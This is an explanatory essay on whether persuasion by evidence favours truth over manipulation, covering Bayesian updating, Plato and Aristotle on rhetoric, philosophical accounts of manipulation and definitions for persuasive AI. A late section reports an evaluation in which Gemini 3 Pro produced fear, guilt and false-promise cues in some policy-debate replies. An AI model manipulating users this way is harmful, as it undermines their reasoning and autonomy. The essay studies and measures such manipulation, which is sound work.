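# Does persuasion by evidence favour truth over manipulation? The case for it, the social constructivist objection, and the governance of persuasive AI

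## The question and the ideas it rests on

Whether persuasion by evidence favours truth is a question in epistemology, the study of knowledge and justified belief, and in the much older study of rhetoric. The usual claim is that arguing from evidence helps true beliefs more than false ones, while manipulation helps both equally. Relativists and social constructivists object that communities settle what counts as evidence, and perhaps what counts as true, so the claim assumes a neutral standard that nobody has.

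A doctor and a salesman each try to persuade a woman with high blood pressure to take a drug. The doctor shows her the results of a trial: how many people took the drug, how many took a placebo, and how many in each group had a stroke. The salesman tries to frighten her by describing someone her age who collapsed at breakfast. Suppose each uses the same method twice, once for a drug that prevents strokes and once for a drug that does nothing. Whose method is more persuasive when the drug works than when it doesn't?

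The salesman can tell an equally convincing story about either drug, so he should sell the useless one about as well as the useful one. The doctor depends on what the trial found, and most trials of useless drugs find no benefit. In an invented example, the salesman convinces 60 patients in 100 whichever drug he is selling, while the doctor convinces 50 in 100 when the drug works and 20 when it doesn't. A method's truth advantage is how much more often it succeeds with true conclusions than with false ones. Here it is 30 percentage points for the doctor and zero for the salesman. One could also measure it by how far each patient's belief moves. The doctor convinces fewer patients than the salesman even when her drug works, so a method that favours truth can still be less persuasive than one that doesn't.

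The comparison is between evidence-based persuasion, which gives the hearer arguments and evidence she can assess, and manipulation, which misuses or gets around her judgement. It does not depend on whether the speaker is honest. The doctor may sincerely present a fluke result for the useless drug, and the salesman may happen to be selling the good one. Philosophers have offered several more precise definitions of manipulation, but this rough one is enough to state the problem.

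### Belief, evidence, argument and truth

People usually believe a claim to some degree. The patient may think the drug probably won't help her but might. A credence is a number that measures this degree of belief, from 0 for certainty that the claim is false to 1 for certainty that it is true. The patient's credence that the drug will help her is, say, 0.3.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Evidence* (2006) describes evidence as whatever can make a difference to what a person is justified in believing. Philosophers disagree about what qualifies. A detective would count a bloodied knife, while some epistemologists count only propositions that a person knows, and others only her current mental states. This dispute matters less for persuasion than the fact that justification depends on a person's total evidence, so a good piece of evidence can lose its force when another arrives.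 Suppose a patient believes that a drug works because of its trial results. If she learns that the manufacturer altered the trial records, the results no longer support her belief, and the encyclopedia calls this an undercutting defeater. If she learns instead of a bigger trial that found no benefit, she has a rebutting defeater, which directly supports the opposite conclusion. Later evidence can defeat either of these in turn. Even a new idea can change how strongly evidence supports a conclusion. The fit between living things and their surroundings plausibly gave less support to the existence of a divine designer once Darwin had supplied a rival explanation.

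The likelihood ratio measures how strongly a piece of evidence supports a claim. It is the probability of that evidence if the claim is true, divided by its probability if the claim is false. Suppose a trial of this size comes out well 80% of the time when a drug works and 5% of the time when it doesn't. The ratio for a good result is then 0.80/0.05, or 16. Bayes's rule, the standard rule for revising credences, multiplies the odds by this ratio:

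odds after the evidence = odds before × likelihood ratio

The patient's credence of 0.3 means odds of 3 to 7. A good result takes them to 48 to 7, a credence of about 0.87. A bad result has a ratio of 0.20/0.95, about 0.21, and takes her down to about 0.08. The salesman's story is different. People collapse at breakfast whether or not this particular drug prevents strokes, so the ratio is close to 1 and her credence in the drug ought to stay at 0.3. If it climbs, something other than support for the claim has moved it. (The story may be decent evidence that strokes are frightening and common. It just isn't evidence about the drug.)

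Bayes's rule determines how people should update their credences on new evidence, but not what credences they should start with. Two people with identical evidence can therefore reasonably hold different credences because they started with different ones. Background knowledge also changes what a person may infer from a given piece of evidence, as Gardiner (2021) notes in *Evidence*. *Change My View*, a 2026 preprint by Freeborn, Alikhani and Sicilia, presents a small model of this in which evidence bears on a claim only through a background belief, such as trust in the source. In an invented example, a patient should have a credence of 0.9 that the drug works if the trial report is trustworthy and 0.3 if it isn't. After reading the report, one patient is 0.9 confident that it is trustworthy and arrives at 0.84, while another is 0.2 confident and arrives at 0.42. The gap of 0.42 is the difference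 in their trust (0.7) multiplied by the difference the report's trustworthiness makes to the credence (0.9 − 0.3 = 0.6).

Neither patient has broken a rule. In a chain this simple, shared evidence still moves both of them in the same direction, but Freeborn and colleagues point out that with more background beliefs in play, shared evidence can rationally push people further apart. They use the example of the US Senate hearing in September 2018 where Christine Blasey Ford and Brett Kavanaugh testified. Before the hearing, 42% of the public were unsure whom to believe. Days later only 22% were unsure, while 73% of Democrats believed Ford and 74% of Republicans believed Kavanaugh. These figures can't show that the testimony caused the split, since many viewers may already have leaned that way. But the model does show that two sides can keep disagreeing over the same evidence even if they reason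 by the same standards.

A deductive argument is valid if its conclusion must be true whenever its premises are, and sound if it is valid and its premises are true. "Every drug that cures mice cures people; this drug cures mice; so it will cure people" is valid but not sound, because the first premise is false. A persuader can build a valid argument for any falsehood by picking suitable premises, but not a sound one. Validity therefore gives truth little advantage over falsehood unless the hearer can check the premises.

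A minimal notion of truth is enough here. A claim is true if things are as it describes them. For example, "this drug prevents strokes" is true if the drug prevents strokes, and false otherwise. This definition doesn't specify how anyone would find out whether a claim is true, and it doesn't require anyone to be certain.

### Plato, Aristotle and asymmetric weapons

The example of the doctor and the salesman has a precedent in Plato's *Gorgias* (fourth century BC; translated by W. R. M. Lamb, 1925). Gorgias, a celebrated teacher of rhetoric, boasts that he has often gone with his brother or other doctors to see patients who refused medicine or surgery, and has persuaded them when the doctor could not. He also claims that if an orator and a doctor competed before an assembly for the post of physician, the orator would get it. Both boasts describe the same skill, which can get a sick man to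 take his medicine or get the wrong man appointed. Gorgias more or less accepts this. He compares rhetoric to boxing, which a trained man can use against his enemies or his own father, and asks that people blame the pupil who misuses it, not the teacher.

Before Gorgias makes these boasts, Socrates separates two kinds of persuasion. He gets Gorgias to agree that belief can be true or false but that there is no false knowledge. Teaching persuades people and leaves them with knowledge, while the rhetoric of courts and assemblies, Gorgias concedes, leaves them with only belief. On this account, teaching has a perfect truth advantage by definition. But evidence can mislead, and a careful person who follows misleading evidence ends up wrong without having been unreasonable. So the modern claim about evidence needs an argument, whereas Socrates' claim about knowledge hardly needed one.

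Plato's account of what happens when the two methods compete is also less optimistic than the modern claim. The orator beats the doctor only before people who know no medicine, but most audiences know none. Before them he doesn't need to know the subject, only to have what Plato calls a device for seeming to know. Socrates classes rhetoric with cookery, as a kind of flattery that aims at what is pleasant and ignores what is best. He says that if a cook and a doctor competed before children over which foods are wholesome, the doctor would starve. Whoever has the more pleasant thing to say has an advantage, which makes rhetoric worse than a method that serves truth and falsehood equally. In the *Phaedrus*, however, Socrates describes a rhetoric that would count as a genuine art, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Plato on Rhetoric and Poetry* recounts. Its speaker must know both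 the truth about the subject and the kinds of soul in the audience.

Aristotle, Plato's pupil, was more optimistic. In *Rhetoric*, he wrote that true things and better things are "practically always easier to prove and easier to believe in". The translation on Perseus, an online library of classical texts, has "more likely to persuade" for the last part, which makes the claim a prediction about which side will persuade people. He reasoned that people have a sufficient natural instinct for truth and usually reach it, and that the facts do not support both sides of a question equally well. His medical examples illustrate the second reason. He says fever is an infallible sign of illness, while fast breathing is only a fallible sign of fever, because a man may breathe hard without one. A speaker who wants to pass off a healthy man as feverish can cite his fast breathing, but has no actual fever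 to cite as proof of illness.

Still, Aristotle conceded that nobody can instruct some audiences, however exact the speaker's knowledge. He complained that other handbooks taught speakers to work on the judge's anger or pity, which he likened to warping a carpenter's rule before using it, and he approved of courts that forbade talk beside the point. That suggests he expected truth to need some protection. When truth lost, he blamed its advocates for speaking badly, which makes his generalisation hard to test, because any defeat can count as the speaker's fault. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Aristotle's Rhetoric* (2002) reads him as treating rhetoric as neutral between true and false, since there may be something persuasive to find on either side, even though the true side is easier to argue.

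The present-day vocabulary comes from *Guided By The Beauty Of Our Weapons*, a 2017 essay by the psychiatrist and blogger Scott Alexander. He called violence, documentaries and emotional rhetoric symmetric weapons, because they work as well for either side, and logical debate an asymmetric weapon, because under good conditions it works better for the side that is right. He mostly wrote of "good guys" and "bad guys", much as Aristotle conflated the true with the better. But whether people are good is a separate question from whether their beliefs are true, and the claim about evidence is easier to examine if it concerns truth alone. An asymmetric method can also favour the worse side, as in Plato's example of the cook. LessWrong's *Asymmetric Weapons*, a wiki page on a discussion forum where many people took up the term, includes a warning about this from the writer Davis Kingsley.

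Conversational AI made all this practical. A single large language model (LLM), an AI system trained on text that can hold a conversation, can argue with millions of people and tailor its case to each one. Its developers can also use training or instructions to influence which methods it uses, a degree of control nobody had over orators or salesmen.

### Four questions that are easy to confuse

People who argue about whether evidence favours truth are often arguing about different questions, and answering one may not settle the others.

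The claim makes sense only if people can tell persuasion from manipulation, at least roughly. This can be hard. The doctor might present accurate stroke figures on a chart that she knows will frighten the patient. Aristotle counted the speaker's character and the hearer's emotions, along with argument, among the proper means of persuasion, but he condemned speakers who pervert a judge's feelings.

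Whether evidence favours truth in principle is a question about hearers who weigh evidence correctly and speakers who don't hide any. It is mostly a matter for logic and probability theory, and answering yes would not show that such hearers exist. Alexander said that his own ideal conditions may never occur.

We need data to tell whether persuasion by evidence favours truth in practice, when hearers may be tired or partisan and speakers choose what to mention. Freeborn and colleagues analysed 3,051 debates on r/ChangeMyView, an online forum where people post an opinion and publicly credit any reply that changes their mind. Conceding a point to the other person was associated with more changed minds, while using logic and evidence was associated with slightly fewer. An LLM assigned those labels with limited human checking, and Freeborn and colleagues caution against making much of the result.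 Even a more reliable result would show how often evidence persuades, not whether it favours truth, because the analysis did not record whether the opinions people moved to were true. Counting only changed minds would also make the doctor, who persuaded 50 patients, look less successful than the salesman, who persuaded 60.

Do "truth" and "evidence" name anything beyond social agreement? Peter Achinstein, a philosopher quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Evidence*, held that a rash may be a sign of a disease even if the medical experts are completely unaware of it. On that view, the rash was evidence before anyone treated it as evidence, and a whole profession can be wrong about what is evidence for what. A thoroughgoing constructivist holds that a rash becomes evidence only when some community with its own training and interests starts to count it as evidence. If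 the constructivist is right, the doctor's 30 points measure only how much better her method spreads the claims her profession already accepts.

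## What separates persuasion by evidence from manipulation

A useful definition of manipulation has to let an observer classify an attempt at persuasion without knowing whether its conclusion is true. If we define manipulation as influence that leaves people with false beliefs, then it never leads anyone to the truth, and any method that occasionally does is better at this by definition. We would need no data to show this, and we would learn nothing about what happens when a doctor and a salesman talk to the same patient.

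The other half of the claim, about manipulation, can become empty in the same way. If manipulation means influence that works equally well for truths and falsehoods, then it has no truth advantage by definition. It would then make no sense to ask whether frightening people works better when the danger is real, though that seems a good question.

### Five accounts of manipulation

Philosophers have often come to manipulation through other questions, such as when it invalidates a patient's consent to treatment. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018) begins with Irving, who has failed to change Tonya's plans by giving her reasons. He might instead charm her, exaggerate, make her feel guilty, nag her or make her doubt her own judgement. People call all of these manipulation, but it isn't obvious what they have in common.

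The idea that manipulation bypasses reason fits subliminal advertising as people imagine it, where a message too brief to notice makes someone buy a Coke, better than it fits Irving's tactics. None of them shuts out Tonya's reasoning so completely, and someone who gives in to a guilt trip has usually thought about it a good deal. Widening the account to every non-rational influence would include a candidate who wears a suit to an interview to make an impression that one day's clothes barely justify, and hardly anyone would call that manipulation. Massimo Renzo, whose view the encyclopedia discusses, holds that manipulators use a person's capacity to respond to reasons in order to make her respond badly. This fits Irving better, but it needs a standard for responding well, and philosophers have several.

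Trickery accounts supply such standards. In 1996 Robert Noggle proposed that beliefs, desires and emotions each have ideals, and that a manipulator tries to make someone fall short of them. A belief should be true, for example, and an emotion should suit the situation. Shakespeare's Iago is the classic case, because he gives Othello false beliefs and unwarranted suspicion and jealousy. Nagging is a counterexample to these accounts, because a teenager can nag for a phone without tricking anybody.

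Trickery theorists also disagree about whose standards determine whether a belief or emotion is faulty. Noggle uses the manipulator's own, so *Influencer-Centered Accounts of Manipulation* (Werner 2024) classes his account as influencer-centred. Others ask whether the resulting belief or emotion really is faulty, which brings truth back into the definition. Taken literally, this test counts an honest doctor who presents a fluke trial result as a manipulator, because the belief she produces is false. Noggle's version avoids this because it depends on what the speaker believes, so a speaker who pushes a claim he thinks false can be manipulating even if the claim turns out to be true.

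Other philosophers treat manipulation as pressure that falls short of coercion. In an example from Ruth Faden, Tom Beauchamp and Nancy King, a doctor makes it clear that he will be upset if his patient refuses a drug. She takes it to stay on good terms with him, though he hasn't convinced her that it is the best course. Not all manipulation works this way, since Iago can manipulate Othello without pressuring him, but most writers on pressure claim only that some does. Pressure also matters less for belief than for action, because the patient can take the drug without changing how confident she is that it works.

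*Technology, autonomy, and manipulation* (Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum, 2019) examines how online manipulation harms people's autonomy. It defines manipulation as hidden influence, meaning influence that its target isn't aware of and couldn't easily become aware of. The definition fits misdirection and gaslighting well, and it explains why people worry about software that has more information about them than they realise.

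Klenk, in *(Online) Manipulation*, answers with cases where nothing is hidden. In one, from Anne Barnhill, a father keeps telling his daughter how sick with fear her parents will be if she visits New York. She sees what he is doing, but feels guilty and cancels the trip. In another, from Moti Gorin, an employee openly tempts a colleague who is a recovering alcoholic to drink, so that she will lose a promotion. Klenk also objects that if manipulation had to be hidden, a car salesman's appeal to pride would stop being manipulation as soon as the customer noticed it. This objection is easier to explain away than the guilt trip, because a customer who sees through a lie hasn't been deceived, even though the salesman lied, and "manipulated" could work the same way.

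Klenk's own account is that manipulation is careless influence. A person manipulates someone when he

- aims to get her to do, think or feel something by a certain method, and
- disregards whether that method reveals to her any reasons she has for doing, thinking or feeling it.

The father and the tempter both count as manipulators. So do many parents of small children, who use whatever works to get their children to put their shoes on. Klenk accepts this, because on this account "manipulation" needn't be a criticism. But the candidate in the suit would probably count as a manipulator too, if he never wondered whether his clothes gave the employer a reason to hire him.

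Some philosophers have tried to combine these accounts. Noggle proposed in 2025 that all manipulation induces a mistake, which may be a faulty belief, a faulty emotion, or giving in to pressure against one's better judgement. Shlomo Cohen argued the same year that no set of conditions will capture every case. In his view, an influence is manipulative to the extent that it resembles operating a person like a machine.

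### Definitions that leave out truth

We don't need to choose among these accounts to ask whether evidence favours truth, but we do need definitions that don't depend on whether the conclusion is true. The rough definitions already in use are enough. Evidence-based persuasion gives the hearer arguments and evidence she can assess, while manipulation misuses or bypasses her judgement.

Influence bypasses someone's judgement when she never weighs anything, as with the imaginary subliminal advert. It misuses her judgement when it depends on her giving something more or less weight than it deserves. The weight evidence deserves is its likelihood ratio, which is the same whether or not the claim is true. A good trial result should raise the patient's credence just as much when it is a fluke as when the drug works. Persuasion by evidence and manipulation can therefore each leave her with a true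 belief or a false one, and the definitions don't determine how often each leads to a true one.

Because these definitions concern how an influence works and not what the speaker intends, they can count sincere people as manipulators. A friend who is terrified of strokes, and whose terror persuades a patient to take a drug, would be manipulating her, though most people wouldn't use that word. The same feature lets the definitions apply to an AI system without anyone having to decide whether it has intentions. They also assume that evidence deserves a certain weight, which relativists dispute, and some critics regard the whole distinction as a product of power.

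### Fear, nudges, experts, flattery and overload

Photographs of diseased lungs on cigarette packets frighten smokers who already know the risks. If every non-rational influence were manipulation, these photographs would be manipulative. On a trickery account they aren't, provided smoking warrants the fear. McKenna (2025), in *The Ethics and Epistemology of Persuasion*, gives a similar example of a film that shows the horrors of factory farming with hardly any narration. The film gives viewers moral reasons without stating them, and someone who changes her mind because of what she saw has responded rationally.

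A frightening picture can therefore be evidence. But the drug salesman misuses the patient's judgement, even if his story is true, because he relies on her treating her fear of strokes as a reason to believe in his drug.

A nudge steers people's choices without forcing them, often by changing how the options are presented. Patients may be more likely to agree to an operation if the surgeon tells them that 90% survive than that 10% die. Both statements describe the same risk, so a patient whose decision depends on the wording is responding to something other than the risk. Defenders of nudging reply that the surgeon has to use some wording. In the encyclopedia's analogy, a man on a crowded train can't avoid bumping into people, but that doesn't excuse him if he uses it as cover to push a rival for a job out of the door.

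Other nudges give people a reason. McKenna draws on the philosopher Neil Levy, who compares automatic enrolment in a pension scheme to a recommendation. An employee with grounds to trust her employer can reasonably treat being enrolled as evidence that joining is a good idea. Some urinals carry a picture of a fly to improve men's aim, but the picture isn't a recommendation and gives them no reason. A patient who doesn't know that the surgeon chose the wording can't weigh it as a recommendation, even if it is arguably one.

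Trust in an expert can count as persuasion by evidence even if the definition requires evidence the hearer can assess. Few patients can check the statistics in a drug trial, but a patient can often find out whether her doctor is qualified, whether he earns anything from the prescription and whether other doctors agree with him. These facts are evidence about how far to believe him, and she responds to them rationally even if she never consciously goes through them. If the salesman puts on a white coat, he fakes this evidence, much as Plato's orator uses a device for seeming to know. Trust of this kind can have a truth advantage, but its size depends on how reliable doctors are, because patients who trust them will also believe what the profession gets wrong about a drug.

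Suppose the salesman tells the patient that she is obviously better informed than most people, and then gives her a sound argument for the drug. McKenna uses Thomas Mitchell and Thomas Douglas's definition of rational persuasion, which requires that the persuader intentionally change the hearer's attitude only by giving her reasons, and that she adopt the new attitude because she recognises those reasons. If the flattery only got her to listen, the argument probably persuaded her. If it stopped her from checking the premises, she may be more confident in the conclusion than she has grounds to be, and manipulation explains the extra confidence. Since the argument is sound, this would be manipulation in favour of a truth. An experiment could test how much the flattery contributed, which a transcript wouldn't show, by giving the same argument to some patients with the compliment and to others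 without it.

A company can manipulate the patient through information overload without falsehood or omission. It might hand her 600 accurate pages, with the liver damage on page 412. She has the evidence but can't assess it before she has to decide, and the company benefits if she takes the report's length as a sign that somebody has checked everything. The hidden-influence account fits this case fairly well, because she doesn't realise that the company chose the length to keep her from finding page 412. The same report would be ordinary evidence for a patient with a month to read it and a pharmacist to help.

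### Honest arguments that leave something out

Anna and Bob are discussing abortion. Anna strongly supports a right to it, and she knows some facts about foetal development that would make Bob wary of her view. She thinks they are true but would mislead him, so she keeps quiet about them. Breakey (2023), in *Is Rational Manipulation Permissible?*, uses this example to define "rational manipulation", which has five conditions:

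1. Anna aims to persuade Bob of a claim.
2. She believes that the claim is true and rationally justifiable.
3. She knows of a fact, argument or other accurate information that she suspects Bob would treat as important evidence against it.
4. She deliberately doesn't mention it, because she is concerned that it would mislead him.
5. Bob has no compelling reason to expect her to leave it out.

The fifth condition excludes much ordinary persuasion. Judges tell jurors that they won't hear certain kinds of evidence. People expect salespeople and politicians to give one side, and nobody expects help from an opponent in a bitter quarrel. A science teacher doesn't manipulate a class by leaving out conspiracy theories. Nor does Anna manipulate Bob if she has only ten minutes and spends them on the points she thinks strongest, or if she knows he has already heard the facts she leaves out. But Breakey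 does count it as manipulation to mention a fact only in the fine print in order to suppress it. That would cover the liver damage on page 412 if the company sincerely believed in its drug.

Doctors are a difficult case. A patient may expect her doctor to stick to medical science, but his duty to obtain informed consent also gives her reason to expect him to tell her anything he believes she would find relevant. A doctor who sees himself as an advocate for a treatment may therefore manipulate a patient who takes him for an impartial adviser.

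Whether Anna manipulates Bob depends on the account. She doesn't if manipulation requires bypassing reason or applying pressure, because Bob reasons throughout and she puts no pressure on him. She probably doesn't by Klenk's definition either, because she cares very much that her arguments show Bob reasons for her conclusion. Noggle's test gives no clear answer. By her own standards she is protecting Bob from a false belief about abortion, but she also lets him believe that he has heard everything he would want to hear. She most clearly manipulates him on the hidden-influence account, since Bob doesn't know that she has selected his evidence and couldn't easily find out. Breakey's reasoning is similar. Anna's influence works beneath Bob's awareness, and the case for calling it manipulation is stronger because she appears to be giving him all the evidence.

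Breakey is right that Anna's silence is manipulation, at least where Bob has good reason to think she is being frank. Her arguments are evidence he can assess. But he also treats her silence as a sign that she knows of no serious difficulty, and she relies on that inference while knowing it is wrong. One conversation can therefore contain both persuasion by evidence and manipulation.

Breakey's second condition requires only that Anna believe her claim, not that it be true. Someone equally sincere on the other side could withhold facts that favour Anna's view for the same reason. Breakey adds that people tend to overrate their own rationality, so they will too readily assume that a fact they dislike is misleading. Keeping the fact from Bob also stops him from pointing out that Anna has misjudged it. Even if he ends up with a true belief, he may lose it when somebody else mentions what she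 left out. Speakers who don't care what is true can also withhold facts, just as they can palter, which means creating a false impression with true statements.

### Changing minds and respecting people

McKenna argues that the aim of changing people's minds rationally often conflicts with the duty to respect them. McKenna doubts that plain facts and explicit arguments satisfy both, or that emotional or value-laden appeals satisfy neither.

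Dan Kahan, who studies science communication, recommends presenting climate change to conservatives as an opportunity for business innovation. McKenna thinks someone persuaded this way can be entirely rational, because the framing removes an obstacle that kept her from considering the science. That seems right if she then considers the science. If she agrees only because the conclusion now sounds conservative, the framing has bypassed her judgement. McKenna makes a similar point about evidence presented without such framing, which people may accept merely because it suits their politics. So if people in an experiment read good evidence and change their minds, that alone doesn't show that the evidence persuaded them.

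Explicit arguments can also be disrespectful. In an example from the philosopher George Tsai, Peter bombards his daughter Claire with reasons to choose law school over graduate study in philosophy. The reasons may be good, and Claire may be rational to accept them, but their timing and the fact that they come from her father make it harder for her to think the decision through for herself. McKenna adds the case of Craig, whose doctor enthusiastically recommends a device for his chronic condition. The doctor doesn't have the condition and can say little about how inconvenient the device would be. He also controls which treatments Craig can get.

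These cases show that evidence-based persuasion can be wrong, but not that it is manipulation or that it favours truth any less. Peter may treat Claire badly while improving the accuracy of her beliefs about legal careers. Craig's case is different, because his doctor knows more about the device's benefits than about its burdens. Even though the doctor has hidden nothing, Craig could rationally accept every argument and still overestimate how well the device would suit him.

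The conflict is sharper when speakers address the public. The philosopher Stephen John argues that a scientist may sometimes give a policymaker an estimate more precise than the evidence supports, if a more honest one would lead her to ignore well-established science. McKenna replies that many people who reject scientific claims already suspect scientists of hiding things, and this conduct gives them grounds for that suspicion. If McKenna is right, misleading people into believing one truth may make them less likely to believe others later. Measuring a method's truth advantage in a single conversation would miss this later effect.

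### Definitions for AI systems

*A Mechanism-Based Approach to Mitigating Harms from Persuasive Generative AI* (El-Sayed, Akbulut and colleagues, 2024) defines two kinds of AI-generated text that are likely to shape, reinforce or change what users believe, prefer or do. Rationally persuasive text does this by providing "relevant facts, sound reasons, or other forms of trustworthy evidence". Manipulative text does it by exploiting cognitive biases and heuristics (mental shortcuts) or by misrepresenting information, in ways likely to subvert or degrade the user's decision-making. Deception, which instils false beliefs, is a special case of manipulation.

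Like the truth-independent definitions above, these depend on the effect on the user's judgement, and they require neither secrecy nor intention. But some of the wording is hard to apply to a question about truth. If "sound" has its logical sense, rational persuasion favours truth by definition. El-Sayed and colleagues probably mean "sound" more loosely, since they accept that rational persuasion can do harm when people lack important information. For example, someone could have good reasons to give a child a nutritious meal without knowing that the child is allergic to it. It is also unclear whether an LLM that argued as Anna does would be "misrepresenting information". And relying on an expert is a mental shortcut, so a chatbot that cites one could seem to exploit a heuristic, though the requirement that manipulation degrade the user's decision-making would exclude most such cases.

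El-Sayed and colleagues admit that the distinction is hard to maintain in practice. Their example is a fitness coach who gives a client scientific evidence for exercise and also shames him about his body. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* likewise lists separating manipulation from legitimate influence as a difficulty. It defines manipulation as influencing someone to achieve a goal without their full awareness or understanding, which is close to the hidden-influence account. *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (2026), a paper from October, defines manipulation as exploiting vulnerabilities in how people make judgements, and treats covertness as common but not essential. Under both definitions, someone can be manipulated into believing something true.

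*Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, including El-Sayed, 2026) offers the most detailed refinement, adding that manipulation deliberately circumvents or weakens a person's reasoning. It also develops the earlier paper's distinction between process harm, which manipulation always does because it undermines someone's reasoning, and outcome harm, which depends on what that person then believes or does. Some legal definitions concentrate on outcomes. For a question about truth, the process is the better basis for a definition, because an observer can identify it before knowing the outcome.

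To measure how a model persuades, Akbulut and colleagues used an LLM to check replies from Google's Gemini 3 Pro in conversations about public policy for eight kinds of manipulative cue, including appeals to fear, appeals to guilt and false promises. When they told the model to use such cues, 30.3% of its replies contained at least one. When they only gave it a side to argue for and told it not to invent misinformation or deceive anyone, 8.8% did. The two versions did not differ significantly in how well they persuaded people on policy.

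A cue is only a rough sign of manipulation, since a truthful warning can also appeal to fear. The wider study, which had 10,101 participants, could not compare how well the model argued for true and false claims, because the model argued for or against policy proposals and, in the other experiments, recommended fictitious investment funds and food supplements.

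## The argument that evidence favours truth

Defining persuasion by evidence and manipulation without mentioning truth leaves open which of them leads people to it more often. Alexander argued that evidence does, in the essay where he called debate an asymmetric weapon. With truth and falsehood in place of his good guys and bad guys, the argument has three premises and a conclusion:

1. True claims have more and better evidence available than false ones.
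2. Hearers respond to the quality of evidence.
3. Fear, charm and force work equally well for any conclusion.
4. So only argument from evidence has a truth advantage.

Alexander uses smoking as one example of the third premise. A health agency can make a moving documentary about a smoker who got lung cancer, and a tobacco company can make one about a man who got cancer from asbestos. If both hire good film-makers, he expects each side to win about half the time, so the side that is right wins only by luck. He doesn't see force as an exception. Antifascists could probably beat fascists in a fight because they outnumber them, but he thinks they outnumber them because people had already rejected fascism for reasons, not because of earlier fights.

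He attached conditions to the second premise. Hearers have to be charitable and intelligent, and he thought a debate could be productive only if both people wanted to talk, respected each other, and accepted that they might be wrong. They also needed to have no audience to impress, be able to look up simple facts, and stick to the subject. He thought hardly anyone had tried debating political opponents this way, so complaints that logic doesn't work on them proved little.

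Even under these conditions he expected argument to work very slowly. He compared it to psychotherapy, where a patient who is sure everyone hates her may need months to start doubting it. When he published a case against voting for Donald Trump, several Trump supporters replied that it had shifted their views a little without changing their vote. Such replies can't show that anyone moved towards the truth, and two readers who leaned towards Hillary Clinton said the pro-Trump comments had nearly convinced them. Still, Alexander thought small shifts were worth having. He reckoned that convincing 2% of people would have reversed three of the previous four US presidential elections.

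### What Bayes's rule guarantees

Suppose a patient has a credence of 0.5 in a claim and is about to read a report on it. Such reports are favourable 80% of the time if the claim is true and 40% of the time if it is false. She knows these figures, and nobody has chosen which reports reach her. A favourable report has a likelihood ratio of 0.8/0.4, or 2, and raises her credence to 0.667. An unfavourable one has a ratio of 0.2/0.6, or one third, and lowers it to 0.25.

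| | Chance of a favourable report (credence 0.667) | Chance of an unfavourable report (credence 0.25) | Expected credence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claim is true | 80% | 20% | 0.583 |
| Claim is false | 40% | 60% | 0.417 |

The last column is the average of the two possible credences, weighted by how likely each report is. The truth advantage, measured in credence, is 0.583 − 0.417, or about 0.17. Yet even though she reasons correctly, there is a 20% chance that a misleading report will leave her at 0.25 if the claim is true, and a 40% chance that one will leave her at 0.667 if it is false.

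In *Bayesian Inference Does Not Lead You Astray... On Average*, Francetich and Kreps (2014) prove the general result. If a hearer updates by Bayes's rule and knows how probable each piece of evidence is under each possibility, her expected credence in the truth is never lower than her starting credence. The two are equal only if the evidence is uninformative. None of the many colleagues they asked knew the result already, though none found it surprising. Francetich and Kreps trace it to a 1965 article by the statistician I. J. Good, who credited Alan Turing with a closely related theorem.

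The example also shows why the result holds. Before reading the report, the patient gives it a 60% chance of being favourable, halfway between 80% and 40%. If the claim is true, the real chance is 80%, which is a third higher. A favourable report also raises her credence by a third, from 0.5 to 0.667. An unfavourable report is half as likely as she expects and halves her credence. These factors always match. When a claim is true, the reports that would raise her credence in it are more common than she expects, and those that would lower it are rarer. Some algebra then gives the size of the effect:

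truth advantage = V / (p × (1 − p))

Here p is her starting credence and V is the variance of her new credence, which is the average squared change, weighted by the chances she gives each report beforehand. In the example V is about 0.042, and 0.042/0.25 is about 0.17. If the evidence can't change her credence, V is zero and there is no truth advantage.

Evidence can mislead people most of the time and still favour truth on average. In Francetich and Kreps's example, Alice has a credence of 0.1 that a die is loaded to show five 20% of the time instead of one time in six. If it is loaded, her first throw has an 80% chance of not being a five, which would lower her credence to 0.096. But a five would raise it to 0.118, so her expected credence after the throw is 0.1006. This average gain is tiny, and someone who watched only a few throws would conclude that evidence works against the truth.

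Hart and Rinott (2020), in *Posterior Probabilities*, strengthen the theorem but warn that evidence can, on average, lower credence in a true claim. A hypothetical drug trial illustrates this with their numbers. A patient thinks it equally likely that a drug is useless, works slightly or works well, so her credence that it works is 0.667. The chance of a good trial result is 37.5% if the drug is useless, 50% if it works slightly and 75% if it works well. If it in fact works slightly, her expected credence that it works falls to 0.657, because a good result is less likely than she thought. That is still above the 0.629 she would reach on average if the drug were useless, so the evidence still supports the claim more when it is true than when it is false.

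### What happens as evidence accumulates

If the patient reads ten independent reports on a true claim, about eight will be favourable. Each favourable report doubles her odds that the claim is true, and each unfavourable one divides them by three. If she starts at even odds, eight favourable and two unfavourable reports bring her to 256 to 9, a credence of 0.97. If the claim is false, about four reports will be favourable and her credence will end up near 0.02. The chance that her credence in a true claim ends up below 0.5 falls from 20% with one report to 12% with ten and 3% with twenty.

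In the long run, the risk of error in such cases goes to zero. *Information and Learning in Economic Theory* (2022) gives the standard example of two people who watch the same independent coin flips but start with different beliefs about the coin's bias. Both eventually learn the bias, and their predictions about all future flips become close. The idea that forecasters come to agree as they learn more goes back at least to Bruno de Finetti in 1937, and David Blackwell and Lester Dubins proved the first general theorem in 1962, according to *Merging of opinions in game-theoretic probability* (Vovk, 2007).

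These convergence results hold only if the two people agree beforehand on which events have zero probability. No evidence can move a patient who is certain that a drug can't work, because multiplying odds of zero by any ratio leaves zero. *Merging and testing opinions* (2014) shows that a condition of this kind is essentially necessary for opinions to merge. Shaffer argues in *Bayesianism, Convergence and Social Epistemology* (2008) that members of real scientific communities often differ more in their beliefs than defenders of convergence suppose.

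Hearers must also know how likely each kind of evidence is if the claim is true and if it is false. Suppose two patients think the source of some reports may be biased. A biased source would give 80% favourable reports whether the claim is true or false. One patient has a credence of 0.9 that the source is honest, and the other 0.5. Both start with a credence of 0.5 in the claim and then read thousands of reports, 80% of them favourable. The first ends up at 0.91 and the second at 0.67. Further reports of this kind won't bring them closer, because a true claim and a biased source would produce the same reports. Acemoglu, Chernozhukov and Yildiz (2016), in *Fragility of asymptotic agreement under Bayesian learning*, show that even vanishingly small uncertainty of this kind can stop people from ever agreeing.

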